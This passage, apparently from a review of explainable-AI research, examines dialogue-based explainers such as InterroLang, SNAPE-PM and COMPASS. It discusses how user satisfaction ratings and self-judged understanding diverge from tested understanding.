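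The translation step can introduce errors. Feldhus and colleagues' best translator produced exactly the right command for 79% to 84% of the questions that study participants typed, depending on the dataset. A general language model given 20 examples in its prompt did so for 67% to 73%. When translation fails, the user may get a correct answer to a question she didn't ask, and she may not be able to tell from the answer.

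InterroLang has no operation for responding to "I don't understand". The user has to think of a better question herself, although the interface offers some ready-made ones to edit. Here it does less than the Lisp adviser did in 1992. Feldhus and colleagues plan for later versions to suggest operations.

Two studies evaluated InterroLang. In the first, ten students tried it and rated each kind of answer positively or negatively. In the second, a simulation test, six participants each tried to predict the model's output for nine cases. They saw the text and one explanation at a time, in random order, and decided after each explanation whether to guess or see another. The table gives the share of positive satisfaction ratings from the first study and of correct predictions from the second.

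| Explanation | Satisfied (%) | Correct predictions (%) | Correct when participants found it helpful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reason | 65.5 | 94.7 | 100.0 |
| Similar training examples | 62.5 | 88.5 | 87.5 |
| Importance of each word | 50.0 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Edit that fools the model | 37.5 | 84.0 | 85.7 |
| Counterfactual | 21.6 | 85.0 | 80.0 |

Satisfaction varies far more than accuracy. Students were three times as likely to be satisfied with a written reason as with a counterfactual, while the gap in correct predictions was about ten percentage points. For counterfactuals, participants did slightly worse when they found the explanation helpful. That comparison is based on at most 13 cases, but Feldhus and colleagues also noticed that explanations sometimes gave people false trust and led them to predict the wrong output.

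The accuracy figures are weak evidence. Four of the six participants had co-written the paper. Participants typically looked at about four explanations before guessing, and a correct guess counted in favour of every explanation they had used, so the figures don't show how much each one helped. Some correct guesses may not have depended on the explanations. The tweet classifier was right 81% of the time, so a person who judged the tweet for herself would often agree with it.

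Feldhus and colleagues conclude that people predict the model's behavior more reliably after a dialogue than after a single explanation. Participants usually chose to see more than one explanation, but because they decided for themselves when to guess, the test can't show how well they would have done after only the first.

### Computed explanations and free rewriting

The written reasons scored highest on both measures, and they were the only explanations in the table that came from other language models instead of being computed from the classifier or its data. In the basic version, a language model received the text and the classifier's label and was asked to explain the label. It could produce a plausible reason without any information about how the classifier had chosen that label. The reason could also reveal the label. A participant who reads that a tweet contains several insults about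 someone's body can guess that the classifier labelled it offensive, whether or not those insults influenced the label.

Moore and Paris (1991) insist in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* that a program must build its explanations from the same knowledge it uses to solve problems. They were worried about text that programmers write in advance, which becomes inaccurate when the system changes. A language model writes its text on the spot, but that text can be just as detached from the system it describes. Feldhus and colleagues point out that most explanation methods need access to a model's parameters, its training data or its gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. A chatbot that sees only the conversation has access to none of these.

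A language model can get round this by calling explanation tools. Feldhus and colleagues proposed this as a next step for InterroLang, with the language model running the whole dialogue and calling an operation whenever it needs a result. Suppose the credit applicant asks what she would have scored if she had owed £3,000, which is 60% of her limits. The tool runs the bank's model with the new figure and returns 42. Without the tool, a language model might make the applicant's mistake of drawing a straight line between the two scores in the conversation, and answer 44.

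The tool guarantees only that the calculation is correct. The language model still has to choose the right tool, pass it the right figures and put the result into words. If it misreads her question as "what if I owed £3,000 less?", the tool will calculate her score with a debt of £1,000 and return 54. The score is correct for that debt, but she would think that a debt of £3,000 would have got her approved.

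Rewriting carries a different risk, because each new version can lose information from the previous one. Mathur and Desai give the example of a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital. A chart shows the entry "prior admissions = +0.78". In a friendlier version, the patient reads that her past hospital visits were the strongest factor. This keeps the ranking but drops the number, so she can't tell how much more this factor counted than the others. For many patients, the simpler wording is worth that loss. If she still doesn't follow, a chatbot might simplify again and tell her that the prediction is high because she has been in hospital a lot. This version drops the ranking too, so she may think that nothing else counted.

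If the chatbot bases each version on the one before, any details it drops stay lost. The Lisp adviser avoided this by returning to its goal and its knowledge base after each "Huh?". Its third attempt was simpler than its first but just as accurate. A chatbot could similarly keep the computed result and write every new version from it, or call a different tool after one failed rewording.

The older approach took a lot of work because people had to write down the knowledge and the explanation strategies in a form the program could use, although Moore and Paris reused many strategies in expert systems for space station faults, computer networks and cardiac intensive care. A language model needs none of this preparation and accepts whatever the user types. It can also always produce an explanation, while a program that computes explanations may find none. InterroLang's counterfactuals came from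 a program that often failed to find any edit that would change the label, which probably explains much of their low rating. A language model writing freely would have suggested an edit every time, and users might well have liked the suggestions better, but the only way to find out whether an edit changes the label is to run the classifier on it.

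## Systems that estimate what the listener understands

The Lisp adviser could record that its user knew a term, or assume that he did, but it couldn't record that he probably knew it. This made it hard to use his silence as evidence that he understood. A program with a graded estimate can raise the estimate a little when the user asks nothing, and raise it further if that user normally asks when he is confused.

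Researchers have built explainers around such estimates for paintings, a board game and the work plans of robots.

### A robot that presents paintings

Agnes Axelsson and Gabriel Skantze, at KTH in Stockholm, built a robot that presents a painting to a listener face to face. The listener's speech, gaze and nods are evidence of different things. *SNAPE-PM* (Robrecht, Kowalski and Kopp, 2025) sorts a listener's feedback into ascending levels taken from the linguist Jens Allwood: contact, perception, understanding and attitude. A listener who murmurs "mm" has probably heard the last sentence. If she asks "so he painted it from memory?", she has understood it, and so must also have heard it. If she has been staring at the door, she has probably missed the sentence and so can't have understood it. A nod could show either perception or understanding.

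*Multimodal Feedback During Robot-Human Presentations* (Axelsson and Skantze, 2022) uses a simpler division into positive and negative signals, which a presenting agent could use to adapt. The robot organises its behaviour with a behaviour tree, a hierarchy of routines that the program checks repeatedly during the talk. In *Modelling Adaptive Presentations in Human-Robot Interaction using Behaviour Trees* (2019), the tree covers engagement, shared attention, turn-taking and feedback. If a listener looked confused when the robot mentioned tempera while presenting a painting, such a tree could make the robot pause to explain the word and then return to the painting.

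In the 2019 study, listeners found the adaptive robot more engaging than a version that did not adapt, but Axelsson and Skantze found no effect on how much of the material listeners retained. Axelsson's thesis, *Adaptive Robot Presenters* (2023), describes a semi-automated experiment of this kind as a Wizard-of-Oz study, meaning that a hidden person did part of the work the machine appeared to do. A later version, in *Do You Follow?* (2023), ran without a hidden person and produced partial results in what people learned. In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024), Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues cite Axelsson and Skantze's work as evidence that adaptive explanations do not consistently beat non-adaptive ones.

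So adapting improved satisfaction, but it had no effect on tested understanding in one study and an inconsistent effect in the other. This may be partly because many facts about a painting stand alone. A visitor who misses the date can still follow the remarks about colour. Adaptation should matter more where each point depends on earlier ones.

### Teaching a game one decision at a time

The rules of Quarto depend on each other in this way. The game has 16 pieces, each tall or short, light or dark, square or round, and solid or hollow. Two players take turns placing a piece on a four-by-four board, and the first to complete a line of four pieces that share a feature wins. Your opponent chooses the piece you must place, so a player who hasn't grasped that rule can't make sense of any advice about strategy. *Bridging the Dual Nature* (2026) also uses Quarto to study explanations, and gives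 another reason for choosing it: the explainer is never uncertain about how the game works. The experiments therefore avoid the question of faithfulness that arises with any explanation of a neural network.

Amelie Robrecht and Stefan Kopp, at Bielefeld University, built a program that explains the board game Quarto. *SNAPE* (2023) treats the explanation as a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential choices with states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and rewards. The state includes what the listener has grasped so far, and each action is something to say next. The program simulates many possible continuations and picks the action that leads to the best ones. The probabilities depend on the listener, so the program sets up the problem again as its model of the listener changes.

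The successor, SNAPE-PM, keeps a separate estimate of how well the listener understands each fact about the game. It also estimates four things about the listener. The listener can respond by clicking a happy or an unhappy face, typing a question, or doing nothing.

| Estimate | What raises it | What the program does when it is high |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | A larger share of positive reactions | Draws more comparisons with other games and adds more detail |
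| Cognitive load (how taxed her working memory is) | Slower typing and more deletions than usual for her | Puts less into each message |
| Attentiveness | More frequent reactions of either kind | Uses examples and comparisons more readily |
| Cooperativeness | More typed questions | Counts silence more heavily as understanding |

The last row improves on Moore and Paris's suggestion to treat silence after a definition as a sign of understanding. Margaret had given her health app no indication that she tends to ask questions, so SNAPE-PM would take her silence as only weak evidence that she understood.

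Suppose the program wants to introduce the rule about the opponent's choice. It can state the rule plainly, or contrast it with chess, where players choose their own pieces. It predicts how well she will understand each version on a scale from 0 to 1:

plain statement: ½ × (1 + 0.5E/c)

comparison: ½ × (1 + E²/c)

E is the listener's estimated expertise, from 0 to 1, and c is the complexity of the fact, from 1 to 3. For a simple fact and a listener with expertise of 0.3, the statement scores 0.575 and the comparison 0.545, so the program states the rule. For a listener with expertise of 0.8, the scores are 0.70 and 0.82, so it makes the comparison to chess. The two methods tie when expertise is 0.5, however complex the fact is.

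If the listener clicks the unhappy face, the program lowers its estimate of how well she understands that rule and can return to it. It might repeat the rule in other words, add a helpful detail (you hand the piece to your opponent), give an example with a big dark piece, or contrast the rule with noughts and crosses. An inattentive listener is more likely to miss an example or a comparison than a repetition. The program sets the chance that she takes in a repetition at (1 + A)/2, where A is her attentiveness, and the chance for an example at A. If her attentiveness is 0.4, the chances are 70% and 40%.

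The estimates also determine the order of topics. The reward for introducing a new fact is the average estimate for its prerequisites, minus one. The reward is −0.3 for a fact whose two prerequisites are estimated at 0.8 and 0.6, and close to −1 for a fact whose prerequisites she has barely understood. Strategy therefore tends to come towards the end, after the rules it depends on.

The formulas for the listener's understanding reflect the designers' assumptions, for example that a comparison with chess helps people who know board games and confuses those who don't. Robrecht and colleagues set the 0.5 in the first formula by hand, but they tied expertise to data from an earlier experiment. In that experiment, people who rated their own expertise higher also gave more positive feedback, but their ratings were not related to negative feedback.

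That is a weak basis, since both measures in the correlation are self-reported. Someone who wants to seem quick may both claim expertise and click the happy face. SNAPE-PM would then treat her as an expert, give her comparisons with games she has never played, and end the explanation early.

Its stopping rule is stricter than waiting for the user to say "I understand". The program moves on from a block of the explanation only when its estimate of how well she understands each fact in the block has reached a threshold, or when she asks it to move on. But her clicks raise those estimates, so a user who clicks the happy face after each message is in effect saying that she understands, one fact at a time.

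The program's explanations varied with the listener's feedback in 2025 tests by Robrecht and colleagues, who simulated five users named after Harry Potter characters. Hermione reacts 90% of the time, and 90% of her reactions are positive. Neville reacts 80% of the time, and 70% of his reactions are negative. Over 140 runs with each, the program took an average of 135 cycles to finish with Hermione and 482 with Neville. It also compared Quarto with other games more often for Hermione and repeated old material more often for Neville.

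Neither character can learn anything about Quarto, because both react at preset rates regardless of the explanation. The runs show that the program adapts to feedback, but it would have adapted the same way if Hermione had only been pretending to understand.

### What players learned, and what they noticed

Robrecht and colleagues had already tested the original SNAPE on people. *A Study on the Benefits and Drawbacks of Adaptivity in AI-generated Explanations* (2023) compared a non-interactive explanation, an interactive one that did not adapt, and an interactive one that did. Both interactive versions helped with general understanding of the game, but only the adaptive one significantly improved deep understanding. The researchers nevertheless concluded that whether to adapt depends on the goal of the explanation, the complexity of the subject and outside constraints. One such constraint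 is time. Mindlin and colleagues summarise earlier findings as showing that interactive explanations can improve understanding but lower efficiency and satisfaction, because they take longer.

The larger test of SNAPE-PM appeared in February 2026. *Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* (2026) reports an online experiment in which 199 people learned Quarto from one of three versions of the program:

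- The baseline gave each fact once, as a plain statement, and accepted no feedback.
- The knowledge-adaptive version used feedback to update its estimates for individual facts, but held the four estimates about the listener at preset values.
- The fully adaptive version updated everything.

Afterwards the participants answered 32 questions, which measured tested understanding in the sense used here. Some questions were about the rules, and others were about what to do in a game shown in progress. The participants also rated the explanation on 13 qualities. The researchers added checks to catch people who had a language model answer the questionnaire, because a pilot had suggested that some did.

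| | Baseline | Knowledge-adaptive | Fully adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of turns | 80 | 147 | 146 |
| General understanding, compared with baseline | – | No significant difference (p = 0.19) | Higher (p = 0.028) |
| Deep understanding, compared with baseline | – | No significant difference (p = 0.24) | Higher (p = 0.036) |
| Satisfaction | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
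| User's own rating of her understanding | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

With about 66 people in each group, the advantage of full adaptation over the baseline works out to a little under half a standard deviation on both measures. This gain is worthwhile because the program requires little effort from its users.

The cause of the gain is less clear. The adaptive groups went through almost twice as many turns as the baseline group, and much of the difference was repetition, examples and answers to questions. Each message stayed on screen for five to eight seconds, so the baseline took roughly 7 to 11 minutes and the fully adaptive version 12 to 19, excluding pauses for typing. People who spend longer on a game and are told the rules more than once will probably remember more of them, whether or not a user model selected the repetitions.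 The experiment had no group that received adaptive sessions copied from other players, with the same number of turns but fitted to the wrong person, so it can't show how much of the gain came from adapting rather than from more explanation.

The study also credits the four estimates about the listener, because only the fully adaptive version beat the baseline. But the knowledge-adaptive group scored between the other two, and its results did not differ significantly from either. Two versions can be almost equally good even when only one of them differs significantly from the baseline. The evidence that full adaptation shortens the explanation is even weaker, since the two adaptive versions differed by about one turn in 147. Full adaptation did combine several facts in one message slightly more often, in 6.5% of turns compared with 5.7%.

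People in the fully adaptive group scored higher on the test than the baseline group, but the study did not detect that they were more satisfied or felt they had understood more. They did rate the explanation as more adaptive and themselves as more in control. The baseline got higher ratings for consistency and, by narrow margins, for structure and relevance. The ratings alone would have given the researchers little reason to prefer the adaptive version, even though people learned more from it.

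Some of the complaints about consistency may have come from a pattern the researchers found in the transcripts. When a player asked about a complicated fact and knew few of its prerequisites, the program would correctly identify the question but explain something else first. This may well have been the right order for teaching, but the player couldn't see the reason, so the program seemed to ignore her. Robrecht and colleagues plan to have the program tell users why it is delaying an answer. They also plan to compare it with an explainer that runs entirely on a language model.

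### COMPASS and the style of a prompt

SNAPE-PM takes its facts from a database that people built and checked. *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, April 2026) presents COMPASS, which has a language model write the text and adapts the instructions that the model receives.

COMPASS explains work plans. In one of the two test cases, three robots and a human worker have to prepare foundations, wire, plumb and finish a ten-room building. Planning software calculates who should do what and offers several plans that trade cost against the chance of success. A robotics expert, a finance manager and a newcomer may all want to know the reasons for the plan. For each of them, COMPASS fills three slots in a prompt, giving 12 possible styles: detail (long or short), tone (technical or casual) and format (numbered list, paragraph or bullet points).

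COMPASS chooses among these styles using a partially observable Markov decision process, a version of the model behind SNAPE for cases where the program can't observe the true state directly. Here, that state is the user's level of attention and understanding. A separate predictor, perhaps a neural network that takes eye movements or heart rate as input, supplies a noisy estimate of it. COMPASS keeps a probability for each possible state and uses these probabilities to weight the value of each style. Vázquez and colleagues assume that a predictor is available rather than building one, and cite research on estimating attention and workload from such signals.

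Unlike SNAPE-PM, COMPASS therefore treats "understanding" as a general level, such as low or high. It does not estimate whether the user has grasped a particular point about the plan. The model sets the user's levels, fills the slots and ends, without a step in which an explanation changes what the user understands.

The user's feedback is to accept or reject the explanation. COMPASS pools these verdicts across everyone with the same profile, so an AI expert who logs in for the first time gets the style that earlier AI experts tended to accept. The value of an option for one slot is

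utility = 5 + k × 15 × r^0.88

where r = (accepted + 1) / (accepted + rejected + 2). The added 1 and 2 give an untried option a rate of one half and keep a single rejection from sinking it. The exponent makes improvements to unpopular options count for slightly more than equal improvements to popular ones. The multiplier k is 1 if the option fits the user's hidden state, 0.75 if it fits partly and 0.5 if it doesn't.

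In a hypothetical example, the listener is a non-expert at the end of a long day. Earlier non-experts accepted long explanations 8 times in 10 and short ones 3 times in 10. In this example, long explanations suit listeners with high attention, and short ones suit those with low attention.

| Option | Utility if her attention is high | Utility if her attention is low |
|---|---|---|
| Long (r = 9/12 = 0.75) | 16.6 | 10.8 |
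| Short (r = 4/12 ≈ 0.33) | 7.9 | 10.7 |

COMPASS gives her the long explanation even if it predicts with certainty that she is too tired to read it, because the long version scores higher whether her attention is high or low. If the short version had been accepted 4 times in 10 instead of 3, its score would rise to 11.9 when her attention is low, and the prediction could then change the choice. The penalty for a bad fit is small enough that a style's popularity can outweigh the estimate of the user's state.

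Vázquez and colleagues demonstrate the adaptation with a scripted scenario in which an AI expert first gets a long technical paragraph. The record for paragraphs among AI experts then changes from 29 acceptances and 8 rejections to 34 acceptances and 57 rejections. This lowers the formula's value for a well-fitting paragraph from 16.9 to 11.3, and COMPASS switches to a numbered list. Later, the predictor estimates that the expert's attention has dropped, and the next explanation is short and in bullet points.

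Experts could also have rejected those paragraphs because of an error, such as naming the wrong robot for the plumbing, and COMPASS would still have responded by changing the format. Its reward has no term for accuracy, so it treats a rejected error the same as a rejected layout and counts an accepted error as a success. If the credit chatbot worked this way and told the applicant in a short, casual paragraph that her brief credit history was to blame, her "I understand" would raise the scores of short text and casual tone. Because COMPASS chooses only the style, it does less damage than systems that select an explanation's content to win approval.

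The system has checks at earlier stages. The planning software computes the plan, so the language model can't invent one. A language model translates the stakeholders' description of the site into a file for the planner, and an expert can review that file. In tests on 20 variants of each case, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 always produced a file that the planner could read. But on the construction variants, the planner found a workable plan for all 20 of DeepSeek's files and for only 4 of 20 from each of the other models. Vázquez and colleagues attribute the failures to incomplete problem descriptions, such as a site where nobody can do the finishing work. If DeepSeek received the same descriptions, its success is odd, and it may have added the missing details itself. Vázquez and colleagues inspected the files and found the relevant information intact, but they leave systematic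 verification to future work.

COMPASS also uses a model checker, a program that proves properties of formal models, to find the prompt settings with the highest expected utility. This guarantees the settings are the best according to the formula. The language model receives the plan along with the prompt. Vázquez and colleagues acknowledge that language models hallucinate, but COMPASS does not compare the finished explanation with the plan.

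### What COMPASS's users rated

The main user study had 32 participants: 15 AI experts, 13 non-experts and 4 people from finance or management. Each read an explanation in the style that COMPASS chose for their profile and rated its detail, tone and format from 1 to 5. They then picked the detail, tone and format they would have preferred, and read a second explanation written to match those choices.

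Finally, they answered the question "Did the new explanation help you better understand the described solution?", again from 1 to 5. Most answered between 3 and 5. This was the study's only measure of understanding, but in this report's terms it measures satisfaction. Nobody had to state which robot would do the plumbing or why one plan cost more than another. The wording also makes agreement more likely, and the new explanation always followed the first, so some people may have understood the plan better simply because they had read about it twice.

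The participants had chosen the second style themselves, so the study didn't test whether COMPASS can learn a person's preferences from acceptances and rejections. Even with that advantage, the second explanation wasn't clearly better than the first. In the construction case, 40 of the 96 individual ratings of detail, tone and format went up, 26 stayed the same and 30 went down. The farming case was somewhat better, with 45 up and 23 down. Three of the four finance and management participants rated the tone of the construction explanation lower when it was in the style they had asked for, though all four had given the first version top marks, so their ratings couldn't rise. Almost all of this group still scored the new explanation 4 out of 5 for helping them understand.

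The slots did not always have the intended effect. Of the 19 people whose first construction explanation was meant to be highly detailed, 12 described it as a summary. If readers can't tell long explanations from short ones, their verdicts give COMPASS little information about which to use.

A separate survey tested whether the explanations looked suited to their intended readers. Five academics with a computer science background read all 72 explanations from both cases and judged whether each was for an AI expert, a domain expert or a non-expert. They were right 49.8% of the time for construction and 62.4% for farming, against the 33% that Vázquez and colleagues expect from guessing. The comparison is rough, because the academics could also answer "unsure", and the construction figures for the three profiles average about 45%, not 49.8%. Explanations for non-experts were the hardest to recognise.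 In the farming case, the academics identified only 23% of them, which is below the guessing rate, possibly because the explanations kept terms from the plans, such as "Pareto optimality", that non-experts had never encountered.

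## User ratings, and how well people judge their own understanding

Vázquez and colleagues wrote their own rating questions for COMPASS. Researchers who want a ready-made questionnaire can use the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues designed for studies of explainable AI (*Metrics for Explainable AI*, 2018). They define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel they understand the system.

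### What the satisfaction scale asks

The user reads eight statements and marks her agreement with each from 1 to 5. The first is that she understands how the system works from the explanation. The others are that the explanation is satisfying, has enough detail, seems complete, tells her how to use the system, is useful for her goals, shows her how accurate the system is, and lets her judge when to trust it. Her answers add up to a total between 8 and 40.

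The credit applicant would probably give the bank's chatbot a high total score, though she might mark it down on accuracy because it never told her how often the model is wrong. She would be honestly rating how the dialogue felt to her, but her score would not show her mistake about 70% utilisation.

Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers which statements were essential or useful for measuring satisfaction. They dropped a ninth statement, about irrelevant details, because many respondents found it confusing. Eight volunteers, all students or junior researchers at an institute where some of the team worked, then rated good and bad explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasting and phone navigation. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30, a large difference that was not statistically significant (p < .08). Eight five-point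 statements can total at most 40 points, so the volunteers apparently rated more statements than the published scale contains.

Even a clearer result would not have shown whether the scale can detect a false explanation. The bad versions were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors, so the volunteers could have marked them down for any of these faults. In the bad account of hurricane forecasting, a computer looks up the path that past hurricanes from the same starting point took most often. The good account describes a simulation of the atmosphere. Someone who knew nothing about forecasting and read only the bad version might have been satisfied with it.

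*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) analyses ratings of counterfactual explanations in 30 scenarios. Explanations that scored well on completeness, consistency, feasibility or trust usually scored well on overall satisfaction too. Good explanations may have several of these qualities at once, but a person's general impression of an explanation may also influence all their ratings of it. An applicant who has never seen a bank's model can't know whether an explanation of it is complete, so if she rates it as complete, she is probably judging how well it reads.

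Hoffman and colleagues propose separate measures of the user's mental model, meaning her picture of how the system works, and of how well she performs with the system, rather than offering the scale as a test of understanding. They treat the idea that satisfying explanations lead to good mental models as a hypothesis. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) adds that an explanation should raise satisfaction and trust only when the system deserves it, so a good explanation of a bad model ought to lower some ratings.

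The scale is still in use. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) gave all its participants a version whose first statement is "Based on the explanations, I understand how the trained model works." A reader could easily take high agreement with that statement as evidence that people understood the model.

### How people rate interactive explanations

Interactivity usually improves some ratings. Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler (2021), in *Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based explanations for recommendations*, showed 170 people a list of 30 recommended hotels. Everyone could click to see why the system recommended a hotel and get a summary of past guests' opinions of features such as its rooms and location. Half could then ask for more, for example by choosing a feature and reading guests' comments about it. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

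| What participants rated | Without follow-up options | With follow-up options |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the explanations | 3.92 | 4.17 |
| Usefulness of the system for deciding | 3.91 | 4.11 |
| Trust in the system | 3.86 | 4.05 |
| Understanding why the system recommended the hotels | 4.02 | 4.08 |

The first three differences are statistically significant. The last is tiny, so people liked the interactive version better but didn't report understanding the recommendations much better. Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler suggest that users needed to be able to write their own questions instead of following fixed links, and that the system lacked a step like Walton's for confirming that users had understood. Some participants also wanted to compare hotels, which the system didn't let them do.

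Only 48% of the people who had the follow-up options used any of them. The averages include those who used none, so part of the improvement may come from knowing that more information was available. People who described themselves as thorough, rational decision-makers rated every version more highly, and this trait was more strongly related to the ratings than interactivity was. Random assignment keeps this trait from biasing the experiment's comparisons, but a bank that compared ratings from two branches could easily mistake a difference between customers for a difference between chatbots.

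The study did not test whether participants correctly understood why they saw a particular hotel. The system asked each participant which five features mattered most, found a past reviewer with similar priorities, and sorted the hotels by the ratings it predicted for that reviewer. A participant could give the highest rating for understanding the recommendations without knowing that they were based on another person's predicted ratings.

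Conati, Barral and colleagues (2019) measured learning as well as ratings in *Toward Personalized XAI*. Their tutoring program teaches an algorithm for solving constraint satisfaction problems, in which every choice must satisfy a set of rules. The program gives students hints about how to use its tools, and one group could also ask why they had received a hint. The 24 students who opened these explanations trusted the hints more, found them more helpful and were keener to use them again than 17 students who had no explanations. But the two groups learned about the same amount, achieving 49% of the possible improvement with explanations and 45% without (p = 0.7).

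The groups were so small that the study could have missed a modest gain in learning. There was little reason to expect a large gain, because the explanations described why the program gave a hint, not how the algorithm works. The higher ratings may also be inflated, because Conati and colleagues left out six students who could have opened an explanation but never did, one of whom wrote that the hint had not been useful to start with. Removing students like that from only one group would make the explanations look more popular than they were.

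Bertrand and colleagues (2023) found across a wider set of user studies that people tended to see interactive explanations as more useful but spent longer on them. The studies had conflicting results on whether interactivity made people overconfident.

Eiband and colleagues (2019) compared real explanations of an algorithm's output with empty ones, which had the form of a reason but conveyed no information, and found that people reported similar levels of trust in both. The credit chatbot could give an empty explanation by telling the applicant that she scored 38 because the model had analysed her financial data. Dialogue gives her some protection because she can ask what the model found, but it doesn't help a customer who accepts the first answer.

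### Better answers without better ratings

Ratings can also fail to show an improvement. *From Philosophy to Interfaces* (Sovrano and Vitali, 2021) compares two ways of explaining why a bank's neural network turned down a customer's loan application. One group saw a fixed explanation, which named the facts that put the customer outside the acceptable range, such as the time since his last credit inquiry. The other group saw the same text with its technical terms linked to overviews. Each overview was arranged under questions such as why, how and what for, and contained more links.

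The 97 participants whose answers counted then took a seven-question test. Those with the links got more questions right (p = 0.036). Their overall satisfaction looked lower on the charts, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.245). They did rate their tool as more cumbersome, on one item of the satisfaction questionnaire (p = 0.004).

The gain in correct answers is also uncertain. Sovrano and Vitali used a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07. Most of the questions were about banking terms, such as what a hard inquiry is and how an account becomes delinquent. Participants could look up the answers while they worked, and those with the fixed explanation could search the web. As with TalkToModel, the scores therefore measure only what people could look up.

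Sovrano and Vitali conclude that satisfaction and success correlate poorly, though showing that would require comparing each participant's satisfaction with their own score. They explain the gap by saying that learning takes effort and that paid participants would rather finish quickly. Other findings fit this. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) cites an experiment by Lage and colleagues in which more complex explanations lowered satisfaction. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) describes a study in which showing people the inside of a model improved their tested understanding without significantly changing how well they felt they understood. The fully adaptive version of SNAPE-PM had a similar result.

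Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) compared lectures in university physics with active learning, where students work on problems in class. The students learned more from active learning but felt they had learned less. A lecturer who chose between the methods by asking students how much they had learned would have chosen the worse one. A few minutes with a chatbot differs from a physics class, but the applicant might react the same way to a chatbot that made her work out her own utilisation.

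### The illusion of explanatory depth

Rozenblit and Keil (2002) coined the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for people's tendency to think they understand how things work in more detail than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. They wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the items.

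The effect can't be entirely due to people becoming more modest about anything after a test, because Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) likewise describes adults as much more accurate at judging their knowledge of facts, procedures and narratives than their knowledge of explanations.

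This may be partly because people find it hard to tell when they fully understand a mechanism. A person asked for the capital of Peru knows at once whether she has an answer, but the applicant has no such signal for the bank's model. She can name the inputs that affected her score, and people who can name the parts of a system often assume they know how the parts work together.

Rozenblit and Keil's participants judged their understanding of things they had known about for years, but in a feedback loop people judge their understanding of something that has just been explained to them. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested that situation with a model that predicts whether borrowers will default.

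Participants played private lenders reviewing 16 loan requests. Each request showed the model's prediction, and colours marked how far each fact about the borrower had pushed that prediction up or down. This is the same kind of feature importance explanation as the credit applicant's table. Participants could sort the requests, load new ones, and invent a borrower to see what the model predicted. In one study, 40 people recruited through a university took part over video with a moderator. In the other, 107 people with degrees took part alone online.

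Users rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several stages. A 1 meant they could name the facts the model used, a 4 meant they understood the relative importance of those facts, and a 7 meant they understood the importance of individual values and how the facts might interact.

| Stage | Average rating, with moderator | Average rating, online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
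| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting the model's output | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing how many predictions were right | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. In six, participants picked one of five ranges for a borrower's predicted risk. In the other two, they picked which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest risk. Someone guessing at random would get 1.86 right on average. The moderated group got 2.85 and the online group 2.66.

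A chatbot that stops when the user is satisfied would have stopped after the second row of the table, where both groups' ratings were highest. By the end, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group had lowered their rating from that point. The online group ended up rating their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanations. The illusion also persisted despite some interactivity. Participants could try as many invented borrowers as they liked, but they couldn't ask the system questions in words.

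Writing an explanation lowered ratings significantly only in the moderated study, where participants spent an average of 10.9 minutes on it, compared with 6.7 online. Chromik and colleagues also recruited the two groups differently, so the moderator may not be the cause. Answering the test questions did not significantly lower ratings in either study. People noticed how little they could predict only after they saw their results.

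The experiment had no group that only rated itself again after a pause, so some of the fall could come from being asked repeatedly. This is probably not the main cause, because the online ratings barely changed over two further rounds and then dropped by a whole point when the results appeared.

Low test scores alone don't prove that the early ratings were wrong. Someone who rates herself 4 claims to know which facts matter most. She could be right and still put a borrower in the wrong risk range. The study also doesn't show how much the explanations contributed to the scores, because nobody took the test before seeing the explanations. A participant could have beaten chance just by assuming that a bad credit record makes default more likely.

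A study that collects only ratings can't detect when people overestimate their understanding. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) examines how well people feel they understand charts about a model when a language model explains the charts. It considers several possible reasons why prior experience with such charts made a difference. Beginners may have more to gain, experts may already know how to read the charts, or participants may be overconfident. These possibilities have very different implications for a designer, and ratings alone can't distinguish between them.

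### What a "yes" is worth

Self-report can still work as a stopping rule when users are overconfident, as long as those who have understood rate themselves higher than those who haven't. If every user overrated herself by two points, for example, the chatbot could subtract two. An average across a group can't show whether the users who have understood give higher ratings.

Reading research has tested this more directly. Participants read several texts, judge how well they understood each one, and take a test on each. The researchers then check whether people score higher on the texts they thought they had understood better. In a meta-analysis, Prinz, Golke and Wittwer found that the relationship was positive but weak on average. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* cites their work to support its claim that illusions of understanding are the rule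 rather than the exception. People may judge their understanding more accurately in a dialogue than when reading a text, because they can ask questions and a bad reply can alert them to a problem.

*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* points out that the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people with little skill overestimate it, is partly a statistical artefact. The lowest scorers on a test include some people who were unlucky that day, and whose self-ratings look too high for that reason alone. This problem doesn't affect Chromik and colleagues' main result, because they tracked the same people's ratings over time and didn't single out low scorers.

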